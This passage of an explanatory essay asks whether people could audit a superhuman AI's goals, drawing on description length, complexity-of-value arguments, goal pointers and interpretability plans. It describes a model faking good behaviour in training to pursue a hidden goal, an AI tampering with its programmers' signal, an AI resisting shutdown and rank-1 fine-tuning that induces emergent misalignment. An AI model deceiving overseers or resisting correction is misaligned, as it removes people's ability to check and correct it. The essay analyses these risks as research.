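# Can people check the goals of a superhuman AI? Description length, partial explanations and the limits of human comprehension

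## What it means for a goal to be long or short

Developers of AI systems decide how a neural network learns but not what it learns, and the finished network is a large set of numbers with no statement of its purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the field as the effort to work out what models learn and why they behave as they do, instead of only watching their outputs.

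One hope for this research is that people will some day read a system's goals from its internals and judge them before relying on the system. Even then, a description of those goals might be too long or too intricate for any person to check, particularly if the system is far more capable than the people checking it. How serious this obstacle is depends on what "long" means. Mathematicians have a precise definition, but it only partly fits the problem.

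### Goals and world models

A goal, or objective, is what a system's choices aim at. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a simple goal as a set of desired states of the world plus a time limit (now, at the next step, or eventually). Simple goals can be combined into sequences, or into alternatives joined by "or". In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

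A world model is the system's internal representation of how things are and how they change. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is used loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, for a set of estimated probabilities that the world moves from one state to another when the agent takes a given action. They proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain such a model, because an outsider could reconstruct it from the agent's choices alone. The outsider gives the agent goals such as "either A or B", where A and B exclude each other. The agent's choice is evidence of which is easier to achieve, and with enough of these choices the outsider can estimate the probabilities. The remaining error is roughly inversely proportional to the square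 root of the number of sub-goals the agent can string together.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully visible world with unchanging rules, and it does not cover agents that care only about the next step. So it proves nothing about any particular language model. But it does make it reasonable to assume that a highly capable system has a detailed world model, and much of the debate depends on that assumption. The theorem doesn't show where in a network a goal would be located, because its proof treats the goal as an input given to the agent.

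Training always involves two goals, the one people want the system to have and the one it ends up with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the general problem using the idea of a proxy goal, which favours much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour after release.

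The goal a network learns and the goal its designers wanted can differ greatly in length. For example, the learned goal "go to that spot" may well be shorter than the wanted goal "get the coin". The claim that human values are too complicated to write down is about the wanted goal, but an auditor who succeeds in reading a network's internals finds the learned one, which could be short, easy to understand and still wrong.

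### Counting bits

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the information in an object by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. This length is called the object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, and is written K(x). Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a string of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print, and with the digits of π, which look patternless but also come from a short program. Most strings can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

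No procedure computes the description length K(x) for every x. A program that outputs x proves that K(x) is at most the program's length, but proving that K(x) is at least some length is much harder. By a theorem of Chaitin's, every system of axioms has a limit L such that no proof within the system can establish that a particular string has a description length above L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) notes that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Someone can therefore show that a goal is short by producing a short description, but the claim that a goal takes a million bits has to rest on informal argument.

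The length also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A Java program together with a Java compiler written in LISP works as a LISP program, so an object's length in LISP exceeds its length in Java by at most the length of the compiler. For any two languages, |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C, where C depends on the languages but not on the object x. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats this constant as negligible for sufficiently complex functions, which is reasonable for a network whose shortest description runs to billions of bits.

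The constant is a bigger problem for goals. A compiler can easily take many thousands of bits, so if two candidate goals differ by a few dozen bits, the constant is far larger than the difference. Someone could even design a language in which one symbol stands for "human flourishing". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, is unsure when the constant matters and does not assume that simplicity is an objective property. Grünwald and Vitányi write that saying an object has a complexity of some number of bits does not, on its own, mean very much.

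A partial remedy is to state what the reader of a description already has. The conditional description length K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, not counting the length of y.

A table of the prime numbers below one million, with a yes-or-no mark for every number, takes a million bits. A Python program that generates them takes about eighty characters, or some 640 bits. A reader who already has a catalogue of 1,024 numbered lists, one of which is the list of these primes, needs only the ten-bit number of that entry. This number is a pointer, and it can be so short only because the catalogue contains the list itself. If the catalogue's compilers had wrongly counted 1 as a prime, the same ten bits would point to the wrong list.

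For an AI system the catalogue is the world model, and the quantity of interest is K(goal | world model). Carlsmith, following the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, starts from a simple sum in which a goal-directed system's complexity is that of its world model, plus that of its procedure for searching for good actions, plus that of its goal. A capable system needs the world model whatever it is after, so a particular goal adds only its conditional length. The other bits have not gone away. Up to a constant,

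K(world model, goal) = K(world model) + K(goal | world model),

where, strictly, the condition is the shortest program for the world model. Carlsmith doubts that real networks divide so neatly into parts, and the language constant survives in the conditional version too. A figure such as "fifty bits" still presupposes some particular way of looking concepts up.

### Short does not mean understandable

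DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games, and beat the strongest existing programs. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, uses AlphaZero to show how odd description length can be. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, run with a fixed random seed, determines everything about AlphaZero. Its description by Kolmogorov's measure is therefore very short, apart from the seed.

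Nobody could learn from that program how AlphaZero plays. Its openings, its valuation of pieces in a given position and its long-range strategy appear only after thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips, and are stored in megabytes of weights. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) therefore had to study the trained network itself. It extracted candidate concepts from the network's internal representations and kept those that could be taught to another AI agent and were absent from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied example positions, with part of AlphaZero's own search as explanation, and all four did better afterwards than at baseline. Four players is a small sample, but they learned something from the network's internals that they could not have learned from the training program.

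This is a problem for any proposal to measure comprehensibility in bits alone. Rao counts an explanation as interpretable when its shortest program fits within a threshold of k bits, where k represents the cognitive capacity available for understanding it. With a simple seed, such as all zeros, the trained AlphaZero would fit within a modest threshold. It would then count as an interpretable explanation of itself, which is not what people mean by the word.

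K(x) counts both structure and noise. A string of coin tosses has close to the highest possible description length, yet "it's random" covers everything worth knowing about it. Kolmogorov saw this problem in the 1970s, and later work on it produced a measure called sophistication. It splits a description into two parts, one for structure and one for noise, and counts only the length of the first. In Grünwald and Vitányi's example, a record of astronomical observations, the first part contains the laws of gravity and the settings of the observation, and the second contains the measurement errors. More exactly, sophistication is the smallest K(S) over all sets S that contain x as a typical member, meaning that K(x | S) is at least log₂|S| − c for some fixed constant c. Given such a set, the shortest description of x is not much shorter than its index in a list of the set's members.

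The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* why both extremes score low. For a simple string, the set can contain just that string, and for a random one, it can contain every string of the same length. Objects that score high are neither simple nor random.

AlphaZero's weights have a short structural part under this definition, so they are not such an object. Aaronson points out that anyone can specify the state of a deterministic process after t steps by giving the starting state, the rule and t, which takes only about log t bits beyond a constant. Training from a fixed seed is such a process, and the definition allows unlimited time for rerunning it. If the seed is long and random, it counts as noise and does not lengthen the structural part.

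People checking an AI system have limited time, so the useful versions of description length include a time limit. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a set time. They pick the program that minimises the sum of its own length and the bits of data it leaves unpredicted, and they call that program's length epiplexity. They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells in which each cell updates by a fixed rule from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict rows of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, using three rules that are about equally short. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, because there was little to learn. They learned nothing about rule 30, whose output looks like noise to an observer with their resources. They kept improving on rule 54 as they trained, and its estimated epiplexity was high. A rule of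 a few bits can therefore produce a lot of structure that a limited observer has to learn piece by piece.

The ARC researcher suggests that the right description of a network like AlphaZero may be a series of programs, each longer than the one before and quicker to run. This is still a conjecture, and the researcher says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. But it fits a human checker's need for a description long enough to be usable in the time available.

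### Three lengths that people confuse

Someone who says that a superhuman system's goals would be too long to check may be referring to the length of the goal, of an account of the whole system, or of the argument that the system is safe.

A system's goal can be much shorter than an explanation of how the system achieves it. AlphaZero's training rewards winning, which the rules of each game define in a few lines, but explaining how it wins would take a great many pages. Rao's results concern explanations of how a system behaves. They treat the system as a function from inputs to outputs and show that an explanation matching it everywhere needs as many bits as the system's shortest program. In Carlsmith's sum, the goal is only one part of that total length, so the bound does not imply that the goal is long. We therefore cannot infer that a goal is unreadable just because the system has a trillion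 parameters.

The safety argument concerns only a particular claim about a system, so it can be far shorter than a full account of it. ARC, for instance, plans to estimate a single quantity, such as the probability that a system causes a catastrophe. Someone can know nothing about how a chess program plays and still be confident that it will not send emails from a computer with no network connection.

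An explanation can also be far longer than the thing it explains. A program of a few lines can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem. Its objective is clear, but the argument that the search will never succeed is Andrew Wiles's proof, which runs to more than a hundred pages and took over three centuries to find. Similarly, someone could read a fifty-bit goal in full and still not know whether pursuing it would be safe.

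Researchers have taken four main positions on the problem, and they differ partly in which of these lengths they worry about. Some argue that a correct goal must be too complex for people to audit, because no short, self-contained specification captures what people want (the "complexity of value" thesis). Others reply that a goal can be a short pointer to knowledge the system already has. A third position, to which ARC's work belongs, is that an explanation may be as long as the network itself, provided that machines can use it. A fourth, close to what Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, is that a partial explanation is enough if it supports the specific claim that a decision to use the system depends on.

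## The view that a correct goal is too complex for people to check

The most pessimistic position is that the goal people want a system to have contains more than anyone can take in. Reading that goal out of a network would then not help much, because nobody could confirm that it was right. The position draws on a thesis about human values from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He developed it for a different purpose, to show that programmers can't write a good goal by hand.

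### Complexity of value

The fullest statement of the thesis is Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016. It is about an AI that must do the right thing, or at least an adequate thing, "without further looking at humans". Its programmers must finish it before they switch it on, and afterwards it can't take advice or study people to find out what they want. Yudkowsky claims that for such an AI to do acceptably well, what it directly wants would have to contain a large amount of information, in Kolmogorov's sense.

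He also puts this as the claim that there is no simple "non-meta" solution. When a reader asked what "meta" meant, his examples included an AI that notices ambiguities in what people have taught it and asks about them. Another was an AI that pursues "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Such goals are indirect, and the thesis leaves open how long their descriptions would be.

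The evidence for the thesis is mostly failed attempts to simplify human values. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods. Yudkowsky argues that even if free people tend to be happier, happiness can stand in for freedom only in the goal of an AI with few options. A powerful AI that cared only about happiness would produce more of it by making a vast number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness.

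Suppose someone tries to explain to an AI what worthwhile happiness is. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After a correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another, a person living in a simulation. When it is told that relationships must be real, it asks what makes a relationship good. Each correction or answer from the person adds something that did not follow from the earlier ones.

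Yudkowsky thinks factual reasoning is different because it has a simple core, a preference for hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Evolution selected people for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and the same abilities later let them discover general relativity. He thinks values have no such core, so an AI that handles several kinds of moral problem well may fail at the next kind. If an AI seems to produce correct moral answers with no apparent source, he thinks it has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

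Yudkowsky breaks the thesis into three claims: that values involve many independent facts, that no elegant principle compresses them, and that losing a small part of them can remove most of the value. He supports the claim about compression by pointing out that most strings can barely be compressed.

But that fact is about strings picked at random, whereas human values came from evolution, upbringing and culture. A short process can produce a result that looks patternless, as the digits of π show. Yudkowsky accepts that there is no general demonstration that every proposed simplification fails, and Chaitin's theorem makes it unlikely that one will be found. The list of failures is still decent evidence that no one-line goal will do, but much weaker evidence that a correct goal has any particular length.

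### Good as a smaller target than smart

Joe Rogero makes a related comparison in *Good is a smaller target than smart* (3 October 2025), which opens *Against Muddling Through*, a series responding to reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Rogero thinks the kind of intelligence that steers the future has a short general form, which is to search the possible actions, find those that best achieve some function X, and take them, though a working version might need a lot of machinery. Rogero's own values are a tangle of conflicting drives, and Rogero would be shocked if they could be described in a few pages. If a target with a longer description is harder to hit, then making a mind good is harder than making it smart.

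The comparison is not quite fair, because it specifies X on one side but not on the other. A system that is competent in practice also needs an enormous world model. Training produces such models without anyone writing them down, so a long description alone doesn't mean that training can't produce something. Rogero anticipates this and lists as possible points of disagreement that description length may not constrain machine learning in the expected way and that real-world competence may be less compressible than values.

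In the footnote most relevant to auditing, Rogero is unsure whether even a whole human brain sets an upper limit on the complexity of its owner's values, because they involve so many edge cases and trade-offs that fully comprehending them might take a much larger mind. If so, Rogero could not confirm a statement of Rogero's own values even if it were correct. Rogero presents this as a suspicion and gives no calculation.

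### From complex values to uncheckable goals

Neither author sets out a complete argument that auditing must fail, but their claims supply most of one:

1. What people want involves many facts that no short rule generates.
2. A goal that omits some of these facts may lead to outcomes with little or no value.
3. A correct goal must contain these facts itself, and cannot direct the system to find them by studying or consulting people.
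4. To confirm that a goal is correct, a person must understand everything it contains.
5. No person can understand so many facts and the trade-offs between them.
6. Therefore no person can confirm that a goal is correct.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which does not follow from the complexity of values or from the danger of omissions. Yudkowsky's thesis assumes it by stipulating that the AI is not allowed to look at humans, but real developers don't have to impose that restriction. If a correct goal can specify where the system should find out what people want, the goal might fit on a page however complicated people are.

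The thesis also does not imply that no person could understand the facts. Yudkowsky's illustrative specification of worthwhile happiness is 1,000 bytes long, or about 170 words, which anyone can read in a minute. He chose the figure for convenience, but it shows that a goal could be too intricate for programmers to invent and still short enough for them to read. Reading the goal would not be a complete check, however, because a person could approve every line and not notice that one was missing.

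Yudkowsky also doesn't think the difficulty is absolute. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, he does not call any of the problems impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries that developers will have little time and that the first serious failure will be fatal. On that view, an audit that takes a century may be possible but would take too long to be useful.

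### Can people value what they cannot comprehend?

People can form preferences only about things they can think about. This seems to imply that they can understand whatever they value, and therefore that they can understand a correct goal.

Yudkowsky accepts part of this. In *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* (2017), he writes that all the complexity needed to specify value must, in some sense, be inside human brains, because people can't discuss what their brains don't point to. Rogero, by contrast, doubts that the brain sets an upper limit on that complexity.

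People can do many things without being able to explain how. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a cat, but nobody can write down the rule they use. Yudkowsky thinks worthwhile happiness would be at least as hard to specify by hand. A person can also find a tune beautiful or a bargain unfair without knowing what produced that judgment. A full description of how the brain makes these judgments could be far too long for the person to follow, even though they make such judgments every day.

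The reply does show that people can judge particular cases. An auditor who cannot understand a goal stated as a rule could still ask what it implies in a given situation and whether that is acceptable. Yudkowsky answers that the cases may not settle everything that matters. If a specification needs 1,000 bytes, a set of labelled examples might leave fifty of those bytes ambiguous, and a powerful system is likely to create situations unlike any in the examples. A complete goal may have to get many different judgements right, even if each one is simple enough for a person to understand.

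### How much the genome can specify

Another reply starts from biology. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

Everything that genes specify about a person has to fit in this space, including the liver as well as any innate motives.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* uses this to put an upper bound on the complexity of human values. With unlimited computing power, someone could simulate human societies from the human genome, the genomes of some crops, and basic data about chemistry and climate, and then study what the simulated people cared about. The inputs total about ten gigabytes. The essay adds that even a bound the size of the human genome may be one or two orders of magnitude too high, because most non-coding DNA probably has little effect, which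 would leave roughly 8 to 80 megabytes.

Defenders of complexity can answer that genes are only one source of what adults value. In terms of description length,

K(values) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + c,

where c is the length of a program that simulates how a person develops. The size of the genome limits only the first term. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes hard-code fairly simple circuitry, such as the brain's learning architecture and reward systems, and that values arise from what this circuitry learns. A short reward function therefore does not guarantee short values, just as a language model with a simple training objective can learn complicated things from its data.

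The bound also assumes unlimited computation, which Yudkowsky's definition rules out. He considers a tiny program that reruns evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. He does not count it as a simple specification of value, because it would need unrealistic computing power and would mistreat the beings it simulated. An auditor would have the same problem with the genome as with AlphaZero's short training program.

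The essay on Kolmogorov complexity therefore also estimates how much information an AI would need if it were only slightly more capable than people. The low estimate, 100 megabytes, is based on how many books a competent reader would need to keep a zoo animal alive or raise a child. The high estimate, a terabyte, is based on a library of a hundred long books on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to sociology. One person could read 100 megabytes of plain text in about 1,100 hours, but a terabyte would take ten thousand times as long. The information in both estimates is mostly facts about bodies, illnesses and societies that a capable system would probably already have in its world model, so the estimates overstate the length of the goal itself.

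*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* draws a more hopeful conclusion from genetics. It suggests that evolution could adjust motivation only through a small number of channels, so human values may vary along only a few dimensions. To see how much this would help, it uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning from an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of k features. The learner can perform nearly as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

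m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where ε is the acceptable shortfall, δ is the chance of failure, and γ reflects how far ahead the expert plans. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, a thousand features call for about 20 billion demonstrations and ten features for about 120 million.

The essay treats these as the numbers a learner needs, but the formula gives only a sufficient number, and a better method might need fewer. Having few features also doesn't guarantee a short description. A commenter on the essay points out that a language model may represent "elephant" with a single direction in its internal activity, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The same could be true of "goodness". Neither calculation shows that a description of values would be short enough to audit, though the genome's finite size does rule out an unlimited number of innate values.

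### Goals that defer to people

The most serious challenge to the argument comes from goals that don't describe human values. The ARC researcher agrees with Yudkowsky that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality, but ARC's preliminary thinking about what to align an AI to relies on deference instead. In the version the researcher finds most plausible, an AI uses the user's current preferences to keep the user safe and help them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. This goal can be stated in one sentence, even if the future self's answers turn out to be complicated.

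Corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down, might be similarly compact. Yudkowsky suggests in Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* that it may have a simple core. The AI would reason as if it were unfinished, its design might contain errors that its makers want to fix, and its calculations might be dangerously mistaken. This core would not depend on the details of human values, so it would be the same if aliens were building the AI. Max Harms, also of MIRI, goes further in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Harms wants an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no views of its own about how the world should be.

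People at MIRI, where the complexity thesis comes from, accept that an indirect goal could be much shorter to describe than human values. Yudkowsky writes that there is no strong reason to think that a rule for identifying limited tasks from observations of people is complex in an absolute sense. He objects that nobody has managed to write such a rule, even as rough pseudocode.

He illustrates the difficulty with an AI that pursues one goal if a signal from its programmers is 1 and another if the signal is 2. The rule is very short, but it gives the AI a reason to tamper with the signal to select the easier goal. The ARC researcher describes the same problem as distinguishing an AI that makes the world good from one that makes the user think the world is good, and calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

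An AI can also stop deferring to people. Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley proposes making an AI uncertain about human preferences so that it has a reason to learn from people. MIRI objects that the AI needs people only while they can still teach it something, an argument that Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains for non-specialists. If the AI's initial assumptions were wrong, it could learn everything it considers relevant and still do something terrible, such as filling the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour.

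Rogero doubts that deference is simple. *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, a later post in the same series, points out that every instruction is ambiguous. An AI has to decide when to ask for clarification, when to stop asking, whose instructions count, and what to do if a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel that carries the instructions. Rogero tentatively concludes that an AI able to handle all this well would in effect pursue its developers' CEV, and that any other AI would eventually misread them. Seth Herd, a researcher whose work the post discusses, replied that the proposal was only for an AI to follow present instructions as the speaker meant them.

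Even if Rogero is right, the conclusion is about how much an AI must understand and do, and the goal itself could still be short. CEV, one of Yudkowsky's own examples of a "meta" solution, would be extraordinarily hard to carry out, but the complexity of value does not show that it would take long to state.

A last objection is that a short goal may be hard to instil. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI's strong confidence that alignment is difficult comes largely from its attempts to specify corrigibility. Arbital predicted that an AI would by default want to avoid being shut down once it understood that shutdown would stop it from acting. A commenter on the post thinks Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 already understands this, and asks sarcastically whether anyone expects it to hack the company to escape retirement. This is a reasonable challenge to the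 prediction, but one model's behaviour is weak evidence about far more capable systems.

None of these answers shows that a correct goal must be long, and Yudkowsky wants it to be short. He writes that if an AI learns its own rule for working out what people want, and the rule has no stable, extremely compact form that people can read, it is unclear how anyone could be confident that good behaviour during development would continue. A rule such as "something good just happened if the humans smiled" might work well on a small scale and fail badly on a large one. He also finds it unnerving to rely on trained-in corrigibility unless its principle is simple enough to check formally.

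### Wrong goals that are easy to catch

The argument also applies only to confirming that a goal is correct. A system might have learned a goal that is simple and wrong, like that of the agent that went to the coin's old location, in which case a short audit would be enough to reject it. If the complexity thesis is right, any short goal that doesn't refer to what people want is almost certainly wrong. Someone who found the goal "make as many diamonds as possible" in a superhuman system could therefore refuse to deploy it without settling any questions of moral philosophy.

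A wrong goal can also have a long description. Rogero notes that it is easy to get something complicated if it doesn't matter which complicated thing you get. An auditor could still reject such a goal after finding one serious error, but that error might be well hidden.

A short goal that does mention people, such as "do what the users would approve of", is harder to judge. It could be the kind of indirect goal that Yudkowsky hopes for, or it could amount to counting smiles. People cannot tell which from its length, because that depends on what "approve" refers to inside the system.

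## The view that a goal can be a short pointer to what the system already knows

"Do what the users would approve of" is a short goal only for a reader who already knows what approval is. A highly capable system probably has that concept, because it has to predict what people will say and do. A more hopeful view is therefore that the goal only has to pick out some of the system's own concepts. That might take very few bits, even if the concepts are as intricate as Yudkowsky thinks human values are.

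### A model with a slot for the goal

Carlsmith starts from a sum of world model, search procedure and goal, which comes from Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Hubinger doesn't expect real networks to look exactly like this. He uses the split to compare models that behave equally well in training for different reasons, and assumes that their lengths differ only because of the goal part.

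The slot could contain a full description of what the developers want, in which case every detail adds to the description length. It could contain a pointer, roughly "find out what the developers want and do that", which only has to be as long as the shortest wording that always leads to the right thing. Or it could contain an unrelated goal, such as collecting gold coins forever, if the model has worked out that behaving well in training will let it pursue coins later.

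Hubinger also describes how training might produce a pointer. Early on, a model playing a game acts on a crude, error-prone detector of gold coins. Meanwhile it learns about the world, until its world model represents gold coins more accurately than the detector does. Connecting its choices to that representation then improves its score more than further repairs to the detector would, so training gradually shifts control from the detector to the representation.

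A short pointer can still point to the wrong thing. A duckling follows the first thing it sees after hatching, which is usually its mother but sometimes a person. Likewise, a system could learn to do whatever a particular person says, or whatever the person in a particular chair says. Such rules are short and usually prescribe the same actions, so Hubinger thinks training would need many corrections to separate them. He expects the unrelated long-term goal to be the simplest, because it doesn't have to refer to the developers' wishes. His model therefore suggests that a system's goal will be short, but gives no reason to think it will be good.

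### Carlsmith's two calculations

Carlsmith wanted to know how much length a model could save by having a simpler goal. One of his calculations limits the size of a concept such as honesty. Language models like GPT-4, with something like a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), seem to understand honesty along with a vast number of other things. Suppose that at most 1% of those parameters represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then

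10¹² parameters × 1% ÷ 10⁴ concepts = 10⁶ parameters per concept.

Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative, since an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words, and with that many concepts the figure would fall to 20,000 parameters. Even a million parameters is only a millionth of the model, so storing a complete copy of the concept in the goal slot would hardly make the model longer.

A million parameters would still be a lot for a person to read. At 16 bits each, they take up two megabytes, as much as several novels, and they are bare numbers. The calculation also gives only an average, and honesty might need more parameters than that. Those parameters would be useless without others that represent people, statements and beliefs, so explaining honesty to a reader who starts with no knowledge would take more than a million.

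The other calculation estimates the length of a pointer to a concept the model already has. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, that could serve as goals. Each could have its own 50-bit pointer, so the average pointer need not be longer than 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, a pointer of that length takes up 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

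This assumes that the wanted goal is already among the concepts, that its address is no longer than average, and that the network encodes addresses fairly efficiently. Training may not find an efficient encoding, so the addresses in a real network could be far longer. Most addresses could not be much shorter, because there are too few short strings.

Carlsmith himself doubts the picture behind the calculation. He is wary of relying on the idea of pointers, and even more wary of the idea of a "database" in which a model looks concepts up. If "pleasure" is entry 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, is entry 125,355, their entry numbers take 4 and 17 bits. But this doesn't explain why simple concepts would come early in the list, when a network might aim at either one with the same "go for that". Carlsmith prefers to ask how many parameters training must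 repurpose before an existing concept guides behaviour. He suspects the differences between goals are very small, but he calls this uncertain territory and doesn't work out the details.

A goal can also combine several concepts. If each reference takes 50 bits, a goal built from 20 concepts takes about 1,000 bits, plus some more to specify how they fit together. The 1,000 bytes that Yudkowsky used to illustrate worthwhile happiness would have room for 160 references. A goal that fits on a page could therefore draw on a great many facts about people.

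A goal's description quickly gets longer when the system lacks a concept the goal refers to. A system with no concept of a human being might describe one as a "featherless biped", but that also fits a plucked chicken, and ruling out each further exception makes the description longer.

### Redirecting a system's search

If a system does have a slot for its goal, people might be able to change what is in it, as John Wentworth proposes in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. With good enough interpretability tools, people would find the system's internal process that searches for plans and its internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as the user's intentions. They would then set the search's target to that concept. This would close the gap between the goal people want and the goal training happens to produce. It would also solve much of the auditing problem, because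 anyone who can overwrite the target can presumably read it.

Wentworth lists several difficulties. The target would probably be a phrase in the system's internal language, not a single concept. People might have to reset the target repeatedly during training, because a system with a bad goal could otherwise emerge before they intervened. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He also thinks the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and even a good one might fail as the system revised its concepts.

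Some commenters on the proposal doubt that search and goal can be separated so cleanly. Searching is slower than using rules of thumb, and a system that compares ten plans has already made most of its important choices in coming up with those ten. One commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its makers could easily set its search to collect as many pawns as possible, but they would also have to rebuild its shortcuts for judging positions and its table of solved endgames, which are both designed for winning.

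Wentworth replies that many rules of thumb depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide for any start and finish. He also points out that people take on all sorts of tasks, and mentions someone whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The critic who raised the problem of slow search eventually agreed that a system could work this way, but still expected real ones to be more specialised.

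The comparison with people is largely inconclusive. Someone who takes on a task for an afternoon keeps the habits, principles and attachments that govern the rest of their life, and no one has found a single place in the brain that holds all of these.

A specialised system would be hard to audit even if its goal were simple. Stockfish's goal has a short description, "win at chess", but the goal shapes its shortcuts for judging positions as much as it shapes the target of its search. A short description of a goal can exist even if nobody could find it by inspecting the system, because having a short description doesn't imply that the system stores the goal in one separate place.

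### Whether an AI would have the right concepts

Wentworth's plan also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind trained or evolved in the same environment come to use roughly the same concepts. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) illustrates this with a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time the only facts about the starting state that help predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. This is as true for a superintelligence or an alien as for a person, so all of them have reason to think about gases in terms of those quantities.

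If concepts such as "person" or "promise" are natural in the same way, a superhuman system would probably have them, and short pointers to them could exist, but nobody has shown that these concepts are natural in this way. Wentworth and a colleague have a partial mathematical theory of which information different minds should pick out. It is roughly the information that many parts of a physical system carry redundantly and that accounts for what those parts have in common. The theory doesn't yet specify how a mind would represent this information, and according to the update, how networks represent it is still a wide-open question.

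*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) explains why this matters to someone reading a network. Researchers tend to pick a unit, such as a neuron or a direction in the network's activity, and assume that each one stands for a concept. They then find that the units respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that researchers picked the wrong units, not that networks are hopelessly complex. He used to think that people couldn't understand evolved organisms, but changed his mind when he learned how much understandable structure biologists had found in them. Even with the right units, someone would have to check that the English translation of a concept means the same thing to human readers as the concept does in the network.

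A commenter on the 2025 update accepts that natural abstractions exist, but makes an exception for concepts that depend on the kind of mind that has them. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for humans but less natural for an AI. How people's values develop as they learn and reflect also seems to depend on how human minds work. The commenter concludes that an AI would need an indirect target such as CEV, and doubts that an AI would form that concept unless it was taught.

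Language models learn from human writing, which weakens this objection. To predict that writing well, a model needs some representation of how people use the word "love", whether or not love is a natural concept. The model might represent human concepts as facts about humans, much as a historian can understand a code of honour without sharing it. A pointer could then refer to such a concept, although the concept might still give wrong answers in unfamiliar cases.

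### Small changes with broad effects

Carlsmith's figures are estimates from first principles. Related experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how small a change to a trained model can be and still alter its behaviour. Most use fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on new data. An efficient form of fine-tuning called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds to each chosen weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter. At rank 1, the thinnest setting, the two matrices are a single column and a single row. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million entries, but its rank-1 adapter has only 10,000 trainable numbers.

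Rank-1 adapters became prominent in work on emergent misalignment, a phenomenon in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that one rank-1 adapter can be enough to cause this. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the set-up by training such an adapter for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. The share of coherent but misaligned answers rose sharply.

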